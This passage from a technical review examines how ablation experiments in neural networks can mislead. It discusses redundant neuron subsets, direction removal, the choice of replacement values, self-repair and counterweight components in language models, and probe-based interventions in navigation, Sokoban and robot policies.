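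The selected neurons can therefore predict hallucinations and affect the model's answers without being the only neurons that do so. A good probe score and a significant ablation effect are not enough to show that a unit is special. The first two diagnostics would be easy to apply to iSEE's published recordings. Computing the correlations between unit 10 and the other 511 units would take seconds.

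### Every subset of twelve neurons

Correlations in recorded activity do not show whether different groups of neurons can have the same effect on behaviour. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this by intervening on all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons.

Each question required two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must first identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as the killer. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and overwrote them with the values they had when the model answered only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An intervention counted as changing the answer if the model's score for "Simba" rose above its score for "Scar". Overwriting all twelve neurons changed the answer for most questions, while overwriting twelve random neurons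 never did.

| Model | Answers changed by all twelve neurons | Smallest sufficient subset (range and median) | Questions with two disjoint sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, it contained at least two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the answer alone. A researcher who found only one of them might have presented it as the mechanism.

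Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 points, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at some of the results, but arithmetic also gives a reason to expect this pattern. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points and the twelve neurons together can shift the scores by 4.5. If their effects add up, two disjoint subsets would each have to shift the scores by more than 3 points to change the answer, or more than 6 in total, which is impossible. With a lead of 2 points, they would need more than 4 in total, so 4.5 could be enough. The effects were roughly additive, though a subset's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model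 was to changing its answer.

The disjoint subsets were identified only from the scores for the first word of each answer, without checking the text the model would go on to write. Overwriting the neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the correct answer's lead considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. The twelve neurons were the strongest candidates by Yavuz's measures, so other sufficient subsets may exist outside the group.

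Altering either of these disjoint subsets was enough to change the answer, which suggests that the model normally used both. If they were backups for each other, altering one would have left the answer unchanged because the other would still work. A concept can therefore lack a single location even though the model is easily disrupted at each of several places.

For a navigation agent, researchers could feasibly ablate all 1,024 subsets of the ten units that rank highest for target visibility. Running hundreds of episodes for each subset would be slow, but they could instead replay iSEE's forced paths and measure how much each ablation changes the probability of stopping when the target is in view.

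### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If many units carry a concept, there is an alternative to finding them all. A direction is a weighted mixture of units, like the one that a linear probe uses. Let $h$ be the list of the units' values and $w$ a list of weights scaled to length 1. Removing the direction means computing

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

where $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum of the units' values. For the identical units A and B, ridge regression gives equal weights, so $w = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2})$. If both units are at +1, the weighted sum is $\sqrt{2}$, and the subtraction leaves both at 0. An L1 probe that happened to choose A gives $w = (1, 0)$, so removing its direction is the same as ablating A and leaves B intact. The choice of penalty thus carries over from the probe to the intervention.

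Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found that the two kinds of ablation had very different effects in a small language model. Some units in each feed-forward layer computed explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats.

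All the units in the layer add to a shared output, so removing a direction from that output removes it from every unit's contribution at once. When Oskin removed the direction for this distinction, the error rose 148 times as much as it did after removing a random direction. For sentence boundaries, which another unit tracks, it rose 228 times as much. Someone who had ablated only the single units would have concluded that the model hardly uses either distinction.

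The ratios exaggerate the effect, because a random direction usually contains little that the model depends on. A stricter control would be to remove a direction along which the activity varies as much as it does along the concept's direction. Removing a direction also removes any other information that lies along it, including information about features that tend to occur with the concept. But the contrast with the single-unit results remains, and Oskin reasonably concludes that a unit can reliably indicate a feature the model uses even if the unit itself isn't necessary.

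Whole layers behaved similarly. Removing the logical units from any one layer after the first did little damage, and the damage from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5 nats across all twelve layers. Removing them from all twelve layers at once did 5.16 nats of damage. Redundancy would produce this gap, because other layers can cover for one layer's missing units only if their own are intact. But the gap by itself is weak evidence of redundancy. Removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units from every layer did 4.63 nats of damage, so a large part of the 5.16 nats probably comes from disturbing so much of the network at once.

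### What a harmless ablation means

Dwivedi and colleagues report that removing 10% of the units had no impact on performance, "suggesting redundancy in the representation". Setting 50 randomly selected units out of 512 to their averages did not significantly affect the ObjectNav agent. Removing 50 random units, or the 50 most relevant to reachability, also barely affected the PointNav agent.

Redundancy would explain this, but there are two simpler explanations. The agent may not use the removed units, or they may be nearly constant, like unit 311, in which case mean ablation changes almost nothing.

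Random selection can also easily miss the units that matter. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the PointNav agents' representation of the target as sparse, with about 5 of 512 units involved. A random selection of 50 units misses all five about 60% of the time, and the agent could then perform normally even if no other units carried the same information. In the ObjectNav agent, removing ten target units reduced SPL much more than removing 50 random ones, so the remaining units could not fully replace those ten.

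A further experiment removed larger numbers of units that were irrelevant to predicting any concept the agent had learned. The percentages are of these irrelevant units, not of all 512 units.

| Irrelevant units removed | PointNav SPL | PointNav success | ObjectNav SPL | ObjectNav success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.879 | 0.227 | 0.455 |
| 25% | 0.659 | 0.865 | 0.225 | 0.445 |
| 50% | 0.314 | 0.578 | 0.204 | 0.419 |

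Removing the first 25% made little difference to ObjectNav and reduced PointNav's SPL by 0.055. Removing another 25% reduced PointNav's SPL by a further 0.345 and its success rate by about a third, so some of these units clearly mattered to the agent. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the removed units may encode concepts they had not investigated. They also suggest that irrelevant units could be deleted to shrink the network or reassigned to another task, which looks risky for the PointNav agent given the last row.

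The drop may also have occurred because several units carry the same information. If a boosted tree uses unit A and ignores its near-copy B, then B counts as irrelevant even though the agent may use it. The removed half could include many such copies of units that carry the distance or direction to the target. This would explain the pattern in the table, since the agent might tolerate losing some copies but not most of them. The same pattern could arise if one or two essential units happened to be in the second batch, or if many small disturbances added up. Repeating the experiment with different random selections would show whether the steep drop is typical.

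To test the credit-sharing explanation, researchers could refit the probes using only the supposedly irrelevant units. If these units still predicted the distance to the target well, they would contain information about it that the first probe didn't need. Luo, Mok and Love did something similar when they excluded the most place-like units from their networks and found that they could still decode location.

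To separate the three explanations for a harmless ablation, researchers could first check how much each removed unit varies and how strongly that variation can affect the action scores through the unit's weights. This identifies the near-constant units. For the others, they could group units whose activity is highly correlated and compare the effects of ablating the removed units alone, their correlated partners alone, and both together.

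| Removed units are | Variation | Removed alone | Removed together with their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Normal | Little effect | Much worse than removing the partners alone |
| Unused | Normal | No effect | Same as removing the partners alone |
| Near-constant | Very low | No effect | Same as removing the partners alone |

Removing more units does more damage even when they have nothing in common, as Oskin's control shows. The joint ablation should therefore be compared with one that removes the partners together with an equal number of uncorrelated units that vary about as much. Other parts of the network may also compensate after an ablation, which can look like redundancy even if no second unit carried the information beforehand. Recording the partners' activity on the same forced path before and after the other units are ablated would help distinguish compensation from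 redundancy.

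## Ablating a unit and the value put in its place

Ablating a unit may leave an agent's behaviour unchanged only because the replacement value is close to the original. It may also severely disrupt behaviour only because the rest of the network does not normally receive the replacement value. The same unit can therefore look irrelevant in one study and vital in another that uses a different replacement value.

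### Three replacements for the same unit

A unit's value on a given input is its average plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this decomposition to compare ablations of attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes the deviation, while resample ablation keeps the average and replaces the deviation with the one from another input.

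Two made-up agents illustrate the difference. Each stops when its stopping score is above 0, and the target is visible in half the steps. In the first agent, unit A is 0.9 when the target is visible and 0.7 when it is not, and the score is 10A − 8. In the second, unit B is always 0.8, another unit V is +1 when the target is visible and −1 when it is not, and the score is 10B − 8 + V. These are the scores with the target visible and not visible:

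| Replacement value | First agent, unit A ablated | Second agent, unit B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Zero | −8 and −8 | −7 and −9 |
| Mean (0.8) | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Value from a step with the target visible | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Value from a step without it | −1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

After zero ablation, neither agent ever stops. B carries no information about the target, and its steady contribution of 8 only cancels the −8 in the formula. A researcher who tried only zero ablation might still conclude that A and B both detect the target. The other replacements distinguish the two units.

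Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, and later components in a trained network may rely on a component's average value as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues suggest in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that this may be why zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same when a unit's average activity is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that language models use to judge grammar. In most of the models, average activity was within about 0.0001 of zero, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where unit averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

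The average also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice, but they averaged over sentences with three different names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, because that is true of all of them. Mean ablation removes only what varies in the reference data, so it can't test anything that stays the same there.

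Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's value can do harm. It deletes information about the current input, and it can "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting misleading or inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. Zero, the mean and a value from a randomly chosen input also contain no information about the current input, so any damage they do beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

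On the task that Wang and colleagues studied, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage under all three common methods therefore came from the replacement values. The best replacement for a constant unit like B is its usual value, so optimal ablation would rate B as unimportant even though the agent depends on its level.

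### Twelve neurons that seemed to matter

Yavuz found a case much like unit B in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The outcome was the margin, the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other. Yavuz picked twelve neurons from two layers by how much zeroing them lowered the margin, and intervened only at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

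Zeroing the twelve neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects (R² of 0.99), and no pair interacted noticeably. The ranking of the subsets hardly changed when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24%. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the two options.

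Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals. Yavuz then gave the neurons other values:

| Intervention | Reduction in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero in the twelve neurons | 27% |
| Zero in twelve random neurons | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |
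| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons' activity was almost the same for every question. A neuron's activity typically differed from its average by 0.12, compared with a typical magnitude of 2.53. The answer depended on this steady activity, but Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information specific to Paris or to any other answer.

The neurons' near-constant activity also explains why the other checks went so well. If a steady signal supports the answer to every capital question, removing it will do similar damage on new questions. The selection method also favoured such neurons. It relied partly on an estimate that multiplies a neuron's activity by the margin's sensitivity to that neuron, so a neuron with large, constant activity can score highly.

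The neurons may still carry information that all these questions share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. Replacing their values with ones from a completely different kind of prompt would test that. The experiment is also small, with one model and one random group per question. Zero ablation isn't always misleading in this way. For the two-step questions in the same study, Yavuz also selected neurons by zeroing them, and in Qwen3-1.7B, values from unrelated questions did about as much damage as zeros.

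### How large a dose is zero?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale for comparing replacement values. It requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let $a$ be the unit's value on the current input and $a'$ its value on the partner. They define

$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a, \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

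Here $m$ is the midpoint between the two values, $\Delta$ is the difference between them, and $\lambda(v)$ is the dose from setting the unit to $v$. Leaving the unit at its current value gives a dose of 1, and setting it to the partner's value gives a dose of −1. The midpoint gives a dose of 0 because it is equally far from the unit's values on the two inputs. The values that the unit takes naturally on the pair have doses between −1 and 1.

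For the invented unit A, the midpoint is 0.8. When the target is visible, the difference is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so zeroing the unit is a dose of 2 × 0.8/(−0.2) = −8. This matches the change in the stopping score from 1 to −8. Zeroing the unit therefore inserts the opposite signal at eight times its natural strength, rather than only removing the signal that the target is visible.

Yavuz's neurons would receive an even larger dose. Suppose a neuron's values on two questions lie 0.12 above and 0.12 below a midpoint of about 2.5, a difference of about 0.24. Zeroing the neuron is then a dose of magnitude 2 × 2.5/0.24, or about 21, and its sign depends on which question the model is answering. This is only an illustration, because it combines two studies and because Yavuz's figures are medians across neurons that describe variation between questions, not matched pairs. It still gives an idea of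 how far zero is from these neurons' normal values.

Mean and resample ablation don't give a uniform dose either. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference data contains both classes equally often, but a pair with a small difference can still receive a large dose. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the size of the dose reached 5.1. With resampling, about half the replacement values in a balanced set come from inputs of the same class and change the signal very little, while the other half almost completely reverse it. One random replacement can therefore suggest that a unit doesn't matter when another would show that it does.

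### What mean ablation can detect in iSEE

Dwivedi and colleagues ablated a unit by holding it at its average over the training episodes. This suits units whose values change with a concept. Suppose a unit is 0.8 when the target is visible and −0.4 when it is not, and the target is visible in 10% of the reference steps. The unit's average is then −0.28, close to its "not visible" value. When the target is in view, mean ablation applies a dose of −0.8, almost a full reversal. When the target is out of view, the dose is 0.8 and the unit changes little. The agent should then behave roughly as if the target never appeared.

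Mean ablation is much less informative for a near-constant unit such as unit 311, because it barely changes the unit's value. The agent would behave as before whether its final layer did not use the unit or depended heavily on its steady level.

The exception is a unit whose level differs between the training and test rooms. Dwivedi and colleagues report variance only for the validation episodes, which does not rule out such a difference. If the level were −0.7 in the training rooms and −0.5 in the test rooms, mean ablation would lower the unit by 0.2 at every step. With a weight of 2 in the final layer, that would shift an action's score by 0.4. The agent might then perform worse because the unit was set to its level from the training rooms, even if the unit carried no information about distance.

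Researchers could test whether the steady level matters by raising or lowering the unit's value by a series of fixed amounts and making the same changes to other near-constant units for comparison. An effect would show that the agent depends on the level, but not that the unit encodes distance from the start, since a constant value could equally well be a fixed offset in the network's formulas.

### When other components make up for the loss

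Even a well-chosen replacement value can have little effect if other parts of the network compensate for the ablated unit. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". They identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they mean-ablated all three, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because eight other heads made up for much of the loss.

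Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But *The Hydra Effect* found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When the researchers ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. This was partly because a later attention layer contributed more, and partly because some later layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less once that answer had less support.

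Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating one attention head at a time. They measured it as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the correct word's score and the drop in that score after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the correct word's score rose.

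Part of this repair was a side effect of normalisation. Before computing its output scores, a language model divides its internal activity by a measure of that activity's size. Removing a head often makes this measure smaller, so the remaining contributions end up larger than before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which can disturb the normalisation most.

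Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier component. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain all self-repair.

### Standing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is this kind of cancellation, and that it is already present before anyone intervenes. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons. Giving these neurons their values from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's combined margin for the right answers. The researchers then set the core to a series of doses and measured how much other components contributed to the answer.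 For doses between −1 and 1, they propose the law

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is its contribution when the dose is 0. The slope $\gamma_r$ describes how the component responds to the core's signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it opposes the answer more strongly as the core's signal increases. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

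The researchers tested 81 components downstream of the core, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

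*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence of opposition in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. This opposition developed during training and grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. GPT-2 did not show this pattern between whole layers, so the pattern can't explain how the name movers' backups behave.

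Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe those backups as dormant until the main heads fail. In their experiments, removing the three name movers reduced the gap between the two names' scores, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They also prove that ablating each component only in an otherwise intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. To find backups, they compare a component's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads. This method identified the known backups with a ROC AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

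The two accounts are closer than they may seem. A component can contribute nothing in the intact model and still follow Ahmad and colleagues' law, for instance if $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.6 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.6. At a dose of 1 the two terms cancel, and the contribution grows steadily as the dose falls. A true switch would stay at zero until most of the signal was gone:

| Dose given to the main unit | Contribution if the backup responds in proportion | Contribution if the backup is a switch |
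|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two accounts make different predictions only at the intermediate dose, so complete removal cannot distinguish them. This is the best argument for using several doses.

The evidence for the law comes mainly from one true-or-false task and a single position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their effects on words such as "true" and "false" were easy to read, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1. They do not rule out that components elsewhere switch on only after an ablation.

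Zero ablation can also look too favourable when it removes components that oppose a prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin kept only the components that seemed necessary for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% under resampling. Zeroing the other components had also removed those that opposed the prediction. When Oskin instead replaced only the components that seemed necessary, the choice of replacement value made a difference of at most seven percentage points.

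### When an ablation changes nothing

All these results come from language models, whose many layers run one after another. iSEE's agents have a single GRU layer, so overwriting one unit cannot affect the other 511 until the next step. The final layer is linear, so no normalisation at this point can hide the effect of overwriting the unit.

Other units can compensate for an ablated unit at later steps. Researchers could test for this by holding unit 10 at a new value while replaying a forced path and tracking the stopping score at each step. If the score dropped at once and then recovered while the target stayed in view, the rest of the memory would have compensated for the change. If the score never moved much, the change would have had little effect to compensate for, at least through the final layer.

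An agent that chooses its own path can also recover from an ablation by moving. It might miss the target at first, then turn and, a few steps later, get a view from which its remaining units can detect it. The success rate could then stay the same even though the ablation changed what the agent did. A forced path rules this out because the agent sees the same images with and without the ablation.

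*The Hydra Effect* warns that other components may be especially likely to compensate for the loss of an important one, so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and compensation is seldom complete, so the most important ones should still stand out. This argument gives less support to studies that try to rule out a single unit.

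A null result is much more informative if the researchers report how much they changed the unit's value. They could set unit 10 to its values from matched steps with and without the target, and to several values in between. If neither the immediate nor the later scores changed across that range, the agent probably does not use the variation in unit 10 on those paths.

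## From a change in behaviour to a claim about a concept

The success rate is a poor guide to what an ablated unit encodes, because different faults can lower it by the same amount. An agent that can no longer recognise refrigerators will have trouble reaching one, and so will an agent that can no longer turn left.

### Ablating target and obstacle units

Dwivedi and colleagues ablated groups of highly ranked units in the running agents and compared the effects with those of ablating randomly selected units. In the better ObjectNav agent, ablating 10 units relevant to target visibility reduced SPL far more than ablating 50 random units or 50 units relevant to reachability. When they ablated more of the target-visibility units, the success rate also began to fall.

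Their explanation is that the agent first gets worse at identifying targets, so its episodes become longer, and after further ablation it often fails altogether. The random baseline rules out that losing any ten units would do this, but it doesn't show what these ten units contributed. If SPL falls while the success rate holds, the successful episodes have become less efficient. The agent may have walked past the target without noticing it, turned more often on the way, or hesitated near furniture.

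The result for the reachability units is harder to interpret. Ablating them lowered SPL somewhat but raised the success rate, and Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent explored more. If these units signal obstacles, ablating them should make the agent try to walk into things more often, but the study measured only SPL, success and episode length, not blocked moves. Perhaps an agent whose obstacle signal is fixed at its average turns away less readily, covers more floor and finds targets it would otherwise have missed. The simulator can count blocked moves and distinct places visited, which would test this explanation. Without those counts, we can't tell whether the units signal obstacles or make the agent turn.

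### Six units on two lists

The PointNav agent with the smaller encoder performed well without 50 random units or 50 reachability units. But ablating the 50 units ranked highest for distance from the starting point brought SPL and the success rate close to zero, and episodes ran to the limit of 500 steps. This change in behaviour does not by itself show that the agent navigates by keeping track of how far it has come.

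Dwivedi and colleagues found that six of these units were also among the 50 ranked highest for distance to the target. Ablating only those six drastically reduced performance. They conclude that the agent failed because it had lost information about its distance to the target. This is a much better explanation, since a PointNav agent needs that information to stop at the right time.

An overlap of six units is unremarkable. Two unrelated lists of 50 units out of 512 share about five on average (50 × 50/512), and they share six or more about 36% of the time. Likewise, a random set of 50 units contains about five of the top 50 target-distance units, yet ablating random sets did almost nothing. Most units on the target-distance list therefore probably matter little, and the damage probably came from one or two important ones among the six. Unit 406 is the most likely candidate. It ranks near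 the top for both distances, so it must be one of the six, and a random set of 50 would include it only about 10% of the time.

Researchers could ablate unit 406 alone, then the other five shared units, and then the 44 units that appear only on the distance-from-start list. If ablating those 44 units did no harm, these ablations would provide no evidence that the agent uses its distance from the start.

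"Distance to the target" may still be the wrong name for what the agent lost. Its GPS and compass also supply direction, and a unit whose activation rises as the agent approaches its target could combine the two. An agent that has lost only the distance should still head the right way and then wander near the goal without stopping, whereas one that has lost the direction could end up anywhere. Both would use all 500 steps, so episode length cannot distinguish them, but their closest distance to the goal during the episode could.

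### Deriving a prediction from the concept

A stronger test begins before the ablation. The researchers write down which behaviour should change if the unit encodes the concept, in which situations and in which direction, and also what should stay the same. If unit 10 encodes target visibility and the agent uses it, ablating the unit should make the agent stop less often when the target is visible. The agent's path before the target comes into view should not change, and it should not bump into furniture more often. Other accounts of the unit lead to different predictions:

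| What unit 10 contributes | Stopping when the target is visible | Blocked moves | Path before the target is in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target visibility | Less often | No change | No change |
| Nearness of any large object | Less often | More | Changes near furniture |
| A steady level that other units rely on | May change | May change | May change |

A unit that tracks the agent's decision to stop for any reason would also match the first row. Recordings could reveal such a unit, because its value would stay low whenever the target is visible but the agent does not stop.

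The researchers can also do the reverse and raise unit 10 to its usual "visible" value when no target is near. The agent should then stop in the wrong place. Robinson and colleagues did something similar when they activated place cells in mice, which then licked too early. Making the agent stop is more convincing evidence than making it fail to stop, because it is harder to produce a particular behaviour on cue than to disrupt one.

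The baseline needs care too. In iSEE's agents the final layer is linear, so the immediate effect of ablating a group of units $G$ on the score of action $a$ is

$$\Delta_a = \sum_{i \in G} w_{a,i}\,(v_i - h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is a unit's value, $v_i$ is the replacement and $w_{a,i}$ is the unit's weight for that action. Suppose ten target units each change by 0.5 and have a weight of 1 for stopping. Together they shift the stopping score by 5. Fifty random units that each change by 0.1, with weights of 0.2 and random signs, shift it by only about 0.14. The random units would do less damage whatever the two groups encode. A fairer control group would shift the action scores by about as much overall, so that the comparison depends on which actions change and when.

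Ablating units for another concept provides a further control. If ablating the target units impairs stopping but not obstacle avoidance, and ablating the obstacle units does the reverse, general damage cannot explain both results. Dwivedi and colleagues identified both groups of units but evaluated them with the same three scores.

### Steering a Sokoban agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) came close to this standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The board had 8 by 8 squares and four boxes. The agent's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square.

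The probes targeted two concepts. One is whether the agent will step onto a given square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. The other is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Linear probes with only 160 parameters, given the 32 numbers at that square, predicted both concepts far better than probes given the board itself.

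Such a probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each possible answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". To make the agent represent that answer at a square, Bush and colleagues added the weights to the square's activity $g$:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added the weights of randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

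| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A broken agent cannot pass this test because passing requires solving the puzzle. The intervention must change one decision and leave the agent's other skills intact, so a high score is much better evidence than a fall in the success rate.

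The random probes did surprisingly well. Their results for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five probes, so some must have worked often and others hardly ever. The choice of squares may explain part of the effect, since any strong disturbance along the short route could make the agent avoid it. A stricter control would add a real concept vector with the wrong meaning, such as an unsuitable direction, to the same squares. However, the choice of squares can't easily explain the gap between 80.6% and 4.1% for the box's route at layer 3.

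None of this identifies a single hidden unit, because each $w_k$ is a mixture of 32 units. Bush and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training. The better the probes predicted the two concepts, the more additional levels the agent solved when given extra time to think. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve during training, and their measurements will rise together even if the abilities have little to do with one another.

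### Moving a memory into another run

In an earlier experiment, Wijmans and colleagues took the entire memory of a blind navigation agent at the end of a trip and gave it to a second agent, which had to make the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts, so the memory evidently held usable information about the layout. But the second agent had been trained to use such memories, which makes it in effect a very flexible probe. Its shortcuts therefore do not show that the first agent used the same information.

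Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, avoided this problem by giving the memory back to the same network without further training. Their agent has a GRU and sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it in a 10-by-10 maze. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its memory, so it can take a better route on the next attempt.

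To find out which part of the memory matters, they used canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for mixtures of hidden units that correlate as strongly as possible with mixtures of other measurements, in this case the shape and position of the agent's routes. They then started the agent with a memory copied from a run that had already settled on a good route, and randomised part of it:

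| Memory at the start | Most common time to settle on a good route |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Complete copy | About 50 steps |
| Copy with only the best-correlated mixtures kept | About 50 steps |
| Copy with only the best-correlated mixtures randomised | About 250 steps |

In the last row, the agent did about as well as it does with an empty memory. If random values had simply disrupted the network, the agent should have done worse. It seems to have forgotten the route and searched for it again, as Li and colleagues' account predicts. However, the figures are the peaks of histograms, so a minority of runs could have gone badly wrong without affecting them.

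Li and colleagues do not report what happens when they keep or randomise an equal number of other mixtures. Without this important control, it is unclear how special the best-correlated mixtures are. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) report that random or poorly correlated signals brought negligible gains in an earlier version of the experiment, but they give no figures. The two papers share a first author and report the same change from 250 to 50 steps, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

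Some of the correlation also comes from the actions alone. Li and colleagues constructed random hidden states that produce the same actions as the trained agent. With these states, the first three pairs of mixtures still correlated strongly, but the correlations fell sharply after that. In the trained agent, the correlations stayed above 0.7 for all ten pairs. The later mixtures are therefore more interesting to randomise separately.

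The experiment is good evidence that these mixtures hold what the agent has learned about the route, but it does not separate the goal's direction from its distance. Researchers could change only a mixture that tracks direction and check whether the agent sets off at a different angle but walks equally far. They could also give the agent a memory of a route to the opposite corner, which should make it head for that corner first.

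### Robot features that identify a task

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five such models, mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's activity, as Mueller and colleagues did with language models.

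Grant and colleagues selected features in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model from Physical Intelligence, in two ways. Some features were more active in tasks that involve a concept, such as opening something or handling a bowl, than in other tasks. Others correlated with the robot's movements. Ablating the first group left the success rate at 93%, while ablating the second lowered it by 14 percentage points. Grant and colleagues explain that the second group tracks the motor output and carries little information about a concept. The comparison only suggests that the robot could do without the features that looked most meaningful, because they report neither the number of episodes nor a result for random features.

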